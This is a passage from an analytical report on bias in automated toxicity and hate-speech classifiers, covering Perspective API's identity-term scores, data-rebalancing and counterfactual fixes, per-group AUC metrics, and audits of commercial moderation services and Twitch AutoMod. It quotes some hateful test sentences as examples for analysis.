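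More recently, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, tested the advice that three small language models gave about the 93 groups. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 37 situations, such as whether a doctor should refuse a new patient with a given stigma. They gave the answer defined as biased in 60% of cases for groups that people see as threatening, such as gang members, and in 11% for groups defined by traits such as ethnicity or old age. Some of the 60% may be caution that many people would share, for instance about hiring a gang member. These results can't show whether newer models have stopped scoring sentences as more negative just for mentioning homelessness, because a model that gives biased advice about a group may still judge the tone of a sentence about that group correctly.

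## Why does naming an identity raise a toxicity score?

A toxicity classifier tends to give high scores to harmless sentences about a group if the group's name appeared often in abusive training comments. In August 2017, Perspective API scored "I am a gay woman" at 0.66 and "I am a man" at 0.20.

### How the bias became public

In 2017, Wired magazine used Perspective's scores for 92 million online comments to rank American places by toxicity, and Vermont's commenters ranked as the most toxic. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, tested sentences of her own and found that Perspective gave high scores to sentences in which people said they were black, gay or disabled. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reports her results and adds new ones, such as a score of 0.89 for "I am a black sex worker".

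Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list scores from that August for men and women describing themselves:

| Description added | "I am a ___ man" | "I am a ___ woman" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A site with a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged "I am a black woman" and both sentences in the last row. The bias also affected groups that aren't marginalised, since "I am a white man" scored as high as "I am a gay woman".

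Fortune (2017) reported that hundreds of publishers were experimenting with Perspective. Jigsaw told Engadget that the tool was "still a work in progress" and that it expected false positives.

### Working out the effect of one word

Jigsaw's own researchers traced the problem to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They examined a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

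Bayes' rule can turn these figures into the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic, but it also requires the overall share of toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues don't give that overall share for the training set, but it was 9.6% in a test set sampled from the same data.

P(toxic, given "gay") = P("gay", given toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 0.576

About 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (roughly 370 toxic and 270 harmless), six times the overall rate. The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 75%.

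Suppose a model relies on single words. In "I am a gay man", the other words appear in all kinds of comments and barely change the estimate. The score therefore stays near 0.58, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the sentence. Perspective's actual score was 0.57, but the close match is a coincidence because the real model was more complicated.

Jigsaw's model was a neural network that could take surrounding words into account, but Dixon and colleagues argue that it had too few harmless examples to learn when "gay" is an insult and when it isn't. The imbalance was worst among short comments, so the model was more likely to misjudge people who briefly stated their identity.

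The same calculation gives very different results for other words in the data:

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
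| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

In these Wikipedia figures, "gay" is the only term for which more than half of the comments were labelled toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, teaches that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic. That may be true of other data Jigsaw used, but it doesn't match the Wikipedia figures.

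Word counts don't explain every high score. "Black" was hardly more common in toxic comments than in others, yet "I am a black man" scored 0.80. Perspective was also trained on comments from outside Wikipedia, where "black" may have appeared in more insults. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than overall, but Perspective's first model still tended to overscore harmless sentences containing it. The training set had only about 40 comments with the word. The model may have scored it partly as it scored "gay", since neural networks tend to treat related words alike.

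The Perspective team attributed the higher toxicity scores for names such as "DeShawn" to how the model handled words outside its vocabulary, according to ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*. The names typical of white Americans were all in the vocabulary.

### Is the higher score a mistake?

The score reflects the training data, in which 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic. That would be the right estimate for someone who knew only that a comment contained the word, but a classifier receives the whole sentence, and nothing in "I am a gay man" is rude.

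The same bias in a model can hurt different people depending on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site removes high-scoring comments, its users will find it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than others.

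### Adding harmless examples

If the problem is a shortage of harmless comments containing "gay", an obvious fix is to add some. By the arithmetic above, about 3,200 more would bring the toxic share of comments containing the word down to 9.6%.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, spread over the words with the worst imbalances and over different text lengths. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and when they checked 1,000 passages, 99.5% were. They also trained a comparison model with 4,620 random passages to test whether any improvement came simply from having more data.

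The test set contained 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by filling templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___" with 50 identity terms. The repair reduced the differences between the terms' false positive rates by 29%, while the random passages increased them by 5%. The repair left most of the differences in place, but it barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments, which fell from 0.960 to 0.959.

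Rebalancing the training data can make a classifier wrongly flag far more harmless comments. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) trained models on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity terms. Before the change, one of their neural networks wrongly flagged 3% of harmless comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of the others. Afterwards, the figures were 11% and 6%. The ratio between the two rates fell, but both rates rose. They probably rose because half of the new training set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original comments, which made the network more likely to label any comment toxic.

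### Three AUCs for each group

An overall AUC can hide this kind of bias, because most comments don't mention the group in question. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore calculate three separate AUCs for each group:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless texts that all mention the group. A low value means the classifier can't tell attacks on the group from harmless remarks about it.
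- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless texts that mention the group with toxic texts that don't. A low value means the group's name pushes harmless texts above real abuse, which leads to false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic texts that mention the group with harmless texts that don't. A low value means attacks on the group score below ordinary remarks, which leads to false negatives.

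Six invented comments show why one AUC isn't enough.

| Comment | Mentions gay people? | Toxic? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay people make me sick." | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| "I'm a gay man from Leeds." | Yes | No | 0.70 |
| "The gay choir sings on Friday." | Yes | No | 0.60 |
| "You absolute moron." | No | Yes | 0.65 |
| "Shut up, you clown." | No | Yes | 0.50 |
| "The bus was late again." | No | No | 0.05 |

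Among the three comments that mention gay people, the toxic one scores highest, so the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, because that comment scores above the remark about the bus.

The BPSN AUC compares each of the two insults with each of the two harmless comments about gay people, which gives four pairs. The insult scores higher in only one pair, "moron" (0.65) against the choir (0.60), so the BPSN AUC is 0.25, much worse than guessing. A moderator who wants to catch both insults has to set a threshold below 0.50, which also flags both harmless comments.

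A polite stereotype would cause the opposite failure. If the attack on gay people were worded calmly enough to score 0.03, the remark about the bus would score higher and the BNSP AUC would fall to 0. The low scores for stereotypes about homeless people suggest a similar problem.

### Perspective's first and sixth models

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. They ran both models on the 77,000 template sentences.

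The last two columns of the table are based on another of their measures, the average equality gap. The columns give the chance that a random harmless sentence with the term gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless sentence without it. Without bias, this would be 50%.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Outscores other harmless sentences, first model | Outscores other harmless sentences, sixth model |
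|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 85% | 91% |

The first model usually scored harmless sentences with "homosexual" as more toxic than toxic sentences about other groups. The sixth model mostly corrected this, but it still scored a harmless sentence with "gay" as more toxic than almost any other harmless sentence.

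Both models had high BNSP AUCs, at 0.94 or above. This is weak evidence that Perspective recognises attacks on these groups, because the toxic templates are blunt insults such as "___ people are gross and universally terrible", and none resembles a polite stereotype.

On real comments from Civil Comments, the sixth model did better than the first on texts of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its repair. Results across comments of all lengths changed little. Even on short comments, results didn't improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples, such as black and Asian people.

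Later tests found the same bias with other sentences. Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 0.32 and the same sentence with "a French man" 0.03, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*. Most sites would publish both comments, but the first is much closer to whatever score a site sets for blocking a comment.

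Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, put 2,671 words from three American news programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "Did he say ___?" For "gay", "Muslim", "Jew" and "women", at least one of the five sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. The average for inoffensive words was 0.11. Some of the sentences are odd, which could affect the scores. A reader might wonder why someone "whispered" the word "Jew", for example, but that hardly applies to "women".

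The bias also affected comparisons between the programmes. People rated excerpts from MSNBC's programme as less civil than those from PBS, but Perspective gave PBS a slightly higher average toxicity score. This was partly because more PBS segments contained words that raise the score, and partly because Perspective did not detect MSNBC's sarcasm.

### Disability and the words around it

Perspective also gave higher scores to sentences that mentioned a disability. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, report 0.03 for "I am a tall person", 0.39 for "I am a blind person", 0.44 for "I am a deaf person" and 0.62 for "I am a person with mental illness". Even "I will fight for people with mental illnesses" scored 0.54.

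The effect was much smaller in real sentences. The team took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for people with or without disabilities. The score rose by only 0.007 on average for phrases that disability guidelines recommend. It rose by 0.057 for phrases that the guidelines advise against, but some of those are slurs, so part of that increase is justified.

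These results are consistent with each other. In "I am a deaf person", the word "deaf" is almost the only evidence the classifier has, while a longer sentence contains many other clues. An average can also hide large score increases for some sentences if decreases for others cancel them out. The bias is therefore likely to matter most in short posts, including those where people introduce themselves.

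To find a cause, Hutchinson and colleagues looked at 4,889 comments from Civil Comments that raters had marked as mentioning mental illness. Of these, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of the whole dataset. The team then searched for words that were unusually common in the comments about mental illness. Apart from terms for the conditions themselves, the most strongly associated word was "homeless", with a score of 12.2, followed by words such as "help" (9.7), "treatment" (9.6) and "guns" (8.4). Any score above 1.96 is statistically significant.

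The team had repeated toxic comments to get equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones. This inflates the scores, perhaps about twofold, but even half of 12.2 would be far above the cut-off.

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that frequent talk of homelessness, guns and drugs may give mentions of mental illness a negative association in a model. That is possible, but the 21% share of toxic comments is a more direct explanation. The word scores can't show that "homeless" itself is linked to toxicity, because the comparison used equal shares of toxic comments with and without mentions of mental illness.

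A classifier can also inherit associations from the language model it builds on. The team used BERT, a Google language model, to complete sentences about people with various disabilities. When the sentences were about people without a disability, 18% of the words BERT suggested had a negative sentiment score. The share was 28% for deaf people and 35% for people with limited mobility, but only 9% for people with Down's syndrome. Balancing the toxicity labels wouldn't necessarily remove such associations, because BERT learned them before it was trained to detect toxicity.

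### Swapping or hiding identity terms

Developers can also try to make a classifier ignore which group a text mentions. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested three ways of doing this on a model trained on Wikipedia comments:

- **Swapping** adds copies of the training comments with a different identity term and the same label, so that an insult to gay people also appears as an insult to straight people.
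- **Blinding** replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder.
- **Logit pairing** penalises the model during training whenever a comment and its swapped copy get different scores. Developers choose how strong the penalty is.

The table shows how each method affected the scores of two harmless sentences. The last two columns give the average change in score when the researchers swapped identity terms in short, harmless comments. The first of these columns covers 35 terms used in training, and the second covers terms the researchers had held back from training.

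| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Average change, trained terms | Average change, other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Swapping | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Blinding | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Logit pairing (strongest) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Swapping helped only a little, and it made the differences larger on a set of artificial harmless sentences. Blinding treated the two sentences equally, but it wrongly flagged both at a threshold of 0.5. The placeholder stands for every term on the list, so it also carries the bad associations of the most abused terms. Logit pairing worked best on these sentences.

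None of the methods helped much with terms that weren't used in training, so a developer has to think of a group in advance to protect it. Garg and colleagues took their terms from the 50 that Dixon and colleagues had used, and none of those refers to housing or poverty.

Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 with every method, but the model with the strongest logit pairing missed more of the toxic comments that contained identity terms. It missed 83 that the original model had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular group they mentioned. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" isn't. A model that has to score both sentences the same will either miss the insult or flag the harmless version.

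The team tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the model still treated the identity terms as near-synonyms, so it scored toxic comments almost the same whichever group they mentioned.

The same fix would be a poor choice for "homeless". A model that scored "She looks homeless" the same as "She looks Canadian" would be unlikely to catch the jokes about appearance that Kim and colleagues collected, because the insult lies entirely in the word "homeless".

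*SS-BERT* (2021) instead gives the classifier a score for how subjective each comment is. In one of its examples, a comment about the number of Afghan civilians killed by terrorists scores 0, while a comment about "filthy muslims" scores 1. This could help the classifier avoid flagging factual statements that mention a group. But "Most homeless people would rather beg than work" is also worded as a fact, so a low subjectivity score could make the stereotype look harmless.

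### Does the word "homeless" raise a score?

No published study appears to have measured this directly, and the indirect evidence suggests that any effect is smaller than it was for "gay".

The best clue to how the word "homeless" affects a score comes from the Civil Comments dataset. Of the comments in which Kiritchenko and colleagues found terms for poor or homeless people, 4.5% were labelled toxic, compared with 6.0% of all comments in the test set. By the reasoning that explains the high scores for "gay", these terms should slightly lower a score. But the 4.5% figure also covers terms such as "low-income" and "underprivileged", which few people use as insults, so the share for "homeless" alone could be higher.

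Every post in the study by Ranjit and colleagues contained "homeless", yet most of the harmful generalisations scored below 0.5, so the word doesn't push every text over that threshold. The word could still raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.05 to 0.30, and nobody would notice because both scores are below the threshold.

Other evidence suggests that the word "homeless" raises scores somewhat. It often appears in comments about mental illness, and a model might carry over some of its bias against that topic. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* reports that, in a large set of descriptions of people, those about socioeconomic class had a higher average Perspective score than most other categories, but it doesn't single out "homeless". Hede and colleagues don't list the word among those that raised scores, but they don't say whether they tested it.

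Researchers could find out whether mentioning homelessness raises toxicity scores by adapting the method Hutchinson and colleagues used for disability. They would replace "he" or "she" with "a homeless person" in 1,000 real sentences, do the same with "a tenant", and compare the scores. They should also test short self-descriptions such as "I am homeless", where a single word affects the score most.

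## How can the same service miss attacks and flag harmless speech?

A moderation service can make both errors if it relies more on a text's individual words than on its meaning. It then misses attacks written in polite words and flags harmless texts that contain crude words or the name of a group.

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that five commercial services both missed hateful texts and flagged harmless ones. In a set of statements where most of the hate is implied, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. In a set of short, often crude posts, it missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 42.3%.

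### Five services and four test sets

The team sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Besides Perspective, they tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's text moderation and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They measured the error rates in spring and again in early summer and got consistent results.

Their English texts came from four datasets:

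- ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements about minority groups, most of them without slurs or swear words. One claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin their skin contains.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains real posts, many of which express a stereotype indirectly.
- HateXplain contains short posts, often openly abusive. At least three annotators labelled the group each post targets.
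- Civil Comments contains longer comments from news sites, averaging 48 words.

The researchers chose eight groups they could identify across the datasets: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Muslim people, and women. Homeless people were not among them, so the audit gives no error rates for posts about homelessness.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

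| Service | ToxiGen | Social Bias Inference Corpus | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9%, 7.2% | 25.1%, 12.9% | 20.0%, 44.2% | 8.1%, 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5%, 39.1% | 22.4%, 50.3% | 4.0%, 76.8% | 1.8%, 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 63.9%, 16.4% | 42.0%, 32.0% | 10.3%, 61.2% | 28.1%, 20.4% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% (probably about 54%), 5.6% | 53.4%, 9.0% | 8.9%, 41.1% | 25.6%, 17.1% |
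| Perspective | 75.4%, 1.2% | 55.0%, 21.8% | 20.6%, 42.3% | 20.9%, 3.3% |

Every service missed far fewer attacks in HateXplain than in ToxiGen, but wrongly flagged far more harmless texts. A service that relied on individual words would show this pattern, because most of ToxiGen's attacks are politely worded and many harmless HateXplain posts contain words like "loser" and "coward".

The results for Civil Comments probably overstate the services' accuracy. The audit included only comments on which all raters agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. Even unanimous raters can be wrong, as they were about the hostile comments on poor people that Kiritchenko and colleagues found. If a service failed to flag such a comment, the audit would count that decision as correct.

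### Figures that don't add up

One of OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen must be wrong. If half the texts are hateful, as the paper states, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates:

100% − (33.2% + 5.6%) ÷ 2 = 80.6%

But the paper reports an accuracy of 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% would match that accuracy and come close to the published F1, so the 33.2% is probably the mistake. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are internally consistent. The paper repeats the 33.2% in a second table, and no correction appears to have been published. Changing 33.2% to 54% would move the service from the lowest miss rate of the five to one slightly higher than Amazon's.

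The published accuracies on HateXplain don't fit an even split either, but they all fit a dataset in which about 59% of the posts are hateful. The split doesn't affect the error rates in the table, because each is calculated from only the hateful or only the harmless posts.

Google's many false positives may be partly due to the audit's method. Hartmann and colleagues used Google's highest score for each text across the categories they had matched to the dataset. Their list of Google's categories includes "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Politics", which describe a text's topic, not whether it is abusive. If these were among the matched categories, a harmless sentence about Judaism would count as flagged because it is about religion.

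The results fit this explanation. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The words that contributed most to its false positives included "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax". The team reports that the false positive rate stayed high across several configurations, but doesn't say which categories each included.

Google's results also distort the comparison between groups. The team concluded that the services were less accurate on texts about disabled people than on texts about women. Without Google, the average AUC on Civil Comments is 0.85 for both groups, and on ToxiGen it is 0.81 for disabled people and 0.82 for women. The poor result for LGBTQ people depends less on Google. Without it, the average AUC for this group on ToxiGen is 0.69, the lowest of the eight groups.

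### One threshold for two kinds of text

Perspective was better at ranking harmful text above harmless text on ToxiGen (AUC 0.83) than on HateXplain (0.70), even though it missed three quarters of the ToxiGen attacks. Most of the ToxiGen attacks must have scored higher than most of the harmless statements but still below the threshold, which appears to have been 0.5.

A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more of ToxiGen's attacks. If the scores for attacks and harmless statements follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 means that some threshold would miss about 25% of the attacks and wrongly flag about 25% of the harmless statements. The 75.4% miss rate is due as much to the threshold as to the model's ability to recognise attacks.

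But a site's users write both polite stereotypes and crude jokes, and the site usually applies the same threshold to both. A threshold low enough to catch the stereotypes would push the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged even higher than 42% for posts like those in HateXplain.

### Swapping identity terms

To test whether a group's name alone changes the score, the researchers replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant group and kept the rest of the sentence the same. They used 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian", which produced 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates by Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from HateXplain. They subtracted the score of the sentence about the marginalised group from the score of the other sentence, so a negative result means the marginalised group's name raised the score.

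The average difference for "gay" was −0.24. A harmless sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay", enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. As with Perspective's early models, the likely cause is that "gay" appeared mostly in abusive training texts. The differences were generally smaller in hateful sentences, whose scores were already high and had less room to rise.

Some groups' names lowered the score. Averaged over the five services, "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Terms for Latino people also usually scored lower than their "white" counterparts. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few attacks on Asian and Latino people, which could also explain why the services often miss such attacks.

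Google's service showed no large difference between "Muslim" and "Christian", which surprised the team because it had wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims. This result also makes sense if the topic categories caused the false positives, since replacing one religion with another doesn't change the topic.

Swapping terms is a better test of bias than comparing error rates for different groups, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. It works best on simple sentences, though. In one HateXplain post, for example, the swap turned a complaint about what the Muslim world does to Christians into one about what the Christian world does to Christians. The test also provides almost no evidence about disability, because the templates contain no disability terms and only 31 of the HateXplain sentences do.

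### Each word's share of the score

The second diagnostic test used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a text's score among its words. The researcher replaces different combinations of words with a placeholder, gets a score for each version, and averages how much each word changes the score.

Here is an invented example for the phrase "gay choir":

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
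| None | 0.10 |
| "gay" | 0.50 |
| "choir" | 0.06 |
| "gay choir" | 0.40 |

"Gay" raises the score by 0.40 when "choir" is hidden and by 0.34 when it is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.37. "Choir" lowers the score by 0.04 when "gay" is hidden and by 0.10 when it is visible, so its value is −0.07. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the phrase's score and the score with everything hidden.

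The team calculated these values for texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had misjudged. Identity terms often drove the false positives. For OpenAI's service, the top five words in the harmless ToxiGen texts it flagged were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Perspective's list included "queer", "black" and "terrorist".

In the attacks that the services missed, many of the words that lowered the score were positive or neutral, including "lucky" and "health" for OpenAI, "brave" and "play" for Amazon, and "protect" and "greatest" for Perspective. Such words can appear in an insult, as in this invented sentence: "Disabled people are lucky that the rest of us pay for their health care."

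The evidence about identity terms is stronger than the evidence about positive words, because the swaps confirm it separately. A missed attack has a low score by definition, so some of its words will inevitably appear to have lowered it. "Lucky" may lower the score just as much in harmless texts, where a low score is correct. The lists also contain words such as "steel" and "between" and fragments such as "ple", which are probably noise. The team could have tested the role of positive words by running the same analysis on attacks that the services caught.

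### How many errors do surface words explain?

Two of the researchers read a random 5% of the misjudged ToxiGen and HateXplain texts, 928 false positives and 1,086 misses, and coded the likely reason for each error. The table shows the share of each service's errors that fell under each main code.

| Likely reason | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | | |
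| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur used without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Coders thought it was hateful | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Coders were unsure | 10% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| **Hateful texts missed** | | | | | |
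| Implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Hate that reads like a neutral description | 21% | 19% | 22% | 15% | 20% |
| Positive words | 4% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Coders thought it wasn't hateful | 12% | 11% | 7% | 12% | 11% |
| Coders were unsure | 13% | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% |

Implicit hate accounts for only 19% to 28% of the misses, but polite or neutral wording could also cause the misses coded as neutral descriptions or positive words. Together, the three codes cover 40% to 58% of each service's misses. Of the false positives, 54% to 67% fall under the first five codes, where the text contains a group's name or hateful vocabulary but no hate.

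Surface words could therefore account for roughly half or more of both kinds of error. But the coding isn't an independent test of this, because the researchers looked at the Shapley values while choosing the codes. For example, they coded a flagged text as a neutral mention if the group's name was the only word that raised the score. They also took most of the codes from earlier research on known failures.

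Disputed labels make the error rates less certain, but Perspective's miss rate on ToxiGen stays high even after allowing for them. Suppose 1,000 texts are labelled hateful and Perspective misses 754. If 11% of those misses weren't hateful, as in the coded sample, the miss rate falls from 75% to 73%. Also excluding the 12% that the coders were unsure about lowers it to about 70%.

### Counter-speech and negation

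Someone who argues against a stereotype often has to repeat it. Amazon's service flagged a ToxiGen statement that there is no evidence that gay men and lesbians are more prone to mental illness. "No evidence" lowered the score, but "lesbians" and "gay" raised it more. A reply such as "It's a lie that homeless people are filthy" has the same problem, because it shares most of its words with the insult.

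Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had already tested for this in *HateCheck* (2020), a set of 3,728 short test cases. They interviewed civil society groups and reviewed earlier research to choose 29 kinds of hateful and harmless language, then wrote cases that contrast the two. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists examples, in which the tester fills in the name of a group:

| Test case | Correct label |
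|---|---|
| "[Group] lives do not matter." | Hateful |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless |
| "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Harmless |

A classifier that adds up scores for individual words has trouble with the first two sentences. "Lives" and "matter" are fairly pleasant words, and "deserves to die" sounds like a threat, but a negative word in each sentence reverses the meaning.

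All the models in the original study, including two commercial ones, were too sensitive to particular words and did poorly on counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs. Perspective had fewer problems than the research models and showed no systematic bias against particular groups in these tests. That doesn't contradict the later audit, which included implicit hate and used different sentences.

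Negation caused at most 5% of the false positives in the audit's coded sample. The services may have improved since 2020, or few of the sampled posts may have contained a negated insult. HateCheck is better for testing whether a classifier can handle a particular kind of sentence, while real posts are better for estimating how often the problem arises.

### What has changed since the audit

Only some of the audited services still work as they did in 2024. OpenAI replaced its model in September 2024, about five weeks after the audit ended (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). The new model builds on GPT-4o and is more accurate, especially in languages other than English.

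OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the model may still be biased against some groups. To reduce this bias, OpenAI trained on synthetic sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", labelled hateful if the subject was a group and safe if it was an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these examples improved an earlier version's detection of hateful content. But the description implies that every synthetic sentence naming a group is hateful. If so, the examples can't teach the model that people often mention groups harmlessly.

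For Microsoft, the audit tested Azure Content Moderator, which the company had deprecated in February 2024 and will retire in March 2027. That service has a built-in list of terms, while its successor relies on language models, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. The successor gave ableist remarks low scores in the study by Phutane and colleagues, so the change hasn't solved the problem of missed attacks.

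It is harder to tell for Amazon and Google. Amazon had not disclosed its model's date or version at the time of the audit. Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* list no updates after August 2023, but a software changelog reproduced by Socket, a site that tracks software packages, shows that Google added severity scores and a choice of model version for text moderation in August 2024. Perspective is about to close.

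### A newer audit of Twitch

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) found both errors in AutoMod, which filters live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. In December 2024 and January 2025, they used bots to send more than 107,000 comments to channels that only the team could see.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful comments. On two datasets of implicit hate, it flagged 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had passed, AutoMod removed all of the messages. Those removals were correct, since the slurs made the messages more hateful, but the prejudice in the original messages hadn't been enough to trigger the filter.

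AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach others or to speak positively about a group, although Twitch's guidelines allow this. The team wrote these comments to test the filter, so the figure doesn't show how often AutoMod wrongly blocks ordinary chat messages.

The Twitch study strongly supports the surface-word explanation because the team changed the words and observed the effect. It is only a partly independent check on the earlier audit's error rates, since both teams used ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus and would share any mistakes in those datasets' labels. The Twitch team tested filters for disability, misogyny, sexuality and gender, and race and religion, so its results don't cover homelessness either.

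### When the same words get different verdicts

Newer language models make some errors that polite or crude wording can't explain. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of these models on HateCheck in September 2026. Each scored above 95% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of its sentences in training.

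The researchers then looked at 421 templates that HateCheck fills with the names of seven groups, so that only the group changes. Two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. For example, Hy4 didn't flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about other groups.

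The models' explanations suggest why. For 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike or as not being about women as a group. When the same template named at least one other group, its explanation described the sentence as an attack on a protected group. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its verdicts, but the verdicts did change with the group. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex didn't close the gap.

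For false positives, by contrast, most of the apparent difference between groups in the full set of tests disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. The difference came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. The 2024 audit's comparisons of error rates between groups could have the same flaw, because its datasets also contain different sentences about each group.

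## Whose judgement do the training labels record?

A training label usually records the majority judgement of a few raters, but not who they were or how many disagreed. If most raters mistake a group's slang for abuse, or see nothing wrong with a stereotype, a classifier trained on their labels will tend to make the same mistakes.

### From several answers to one label

Several raters usually answer a question about each text without seeing the writer's profile or the rest of the conversation, as with Perspective's training data. Developers then combine the answers, typically by averaging them or taking a majority vote.

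Small changes in the question can change the label. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers about tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. The workers found a tweet offensive to themselves 27% of the time, but thought it could offend someone 42.5% of the time.

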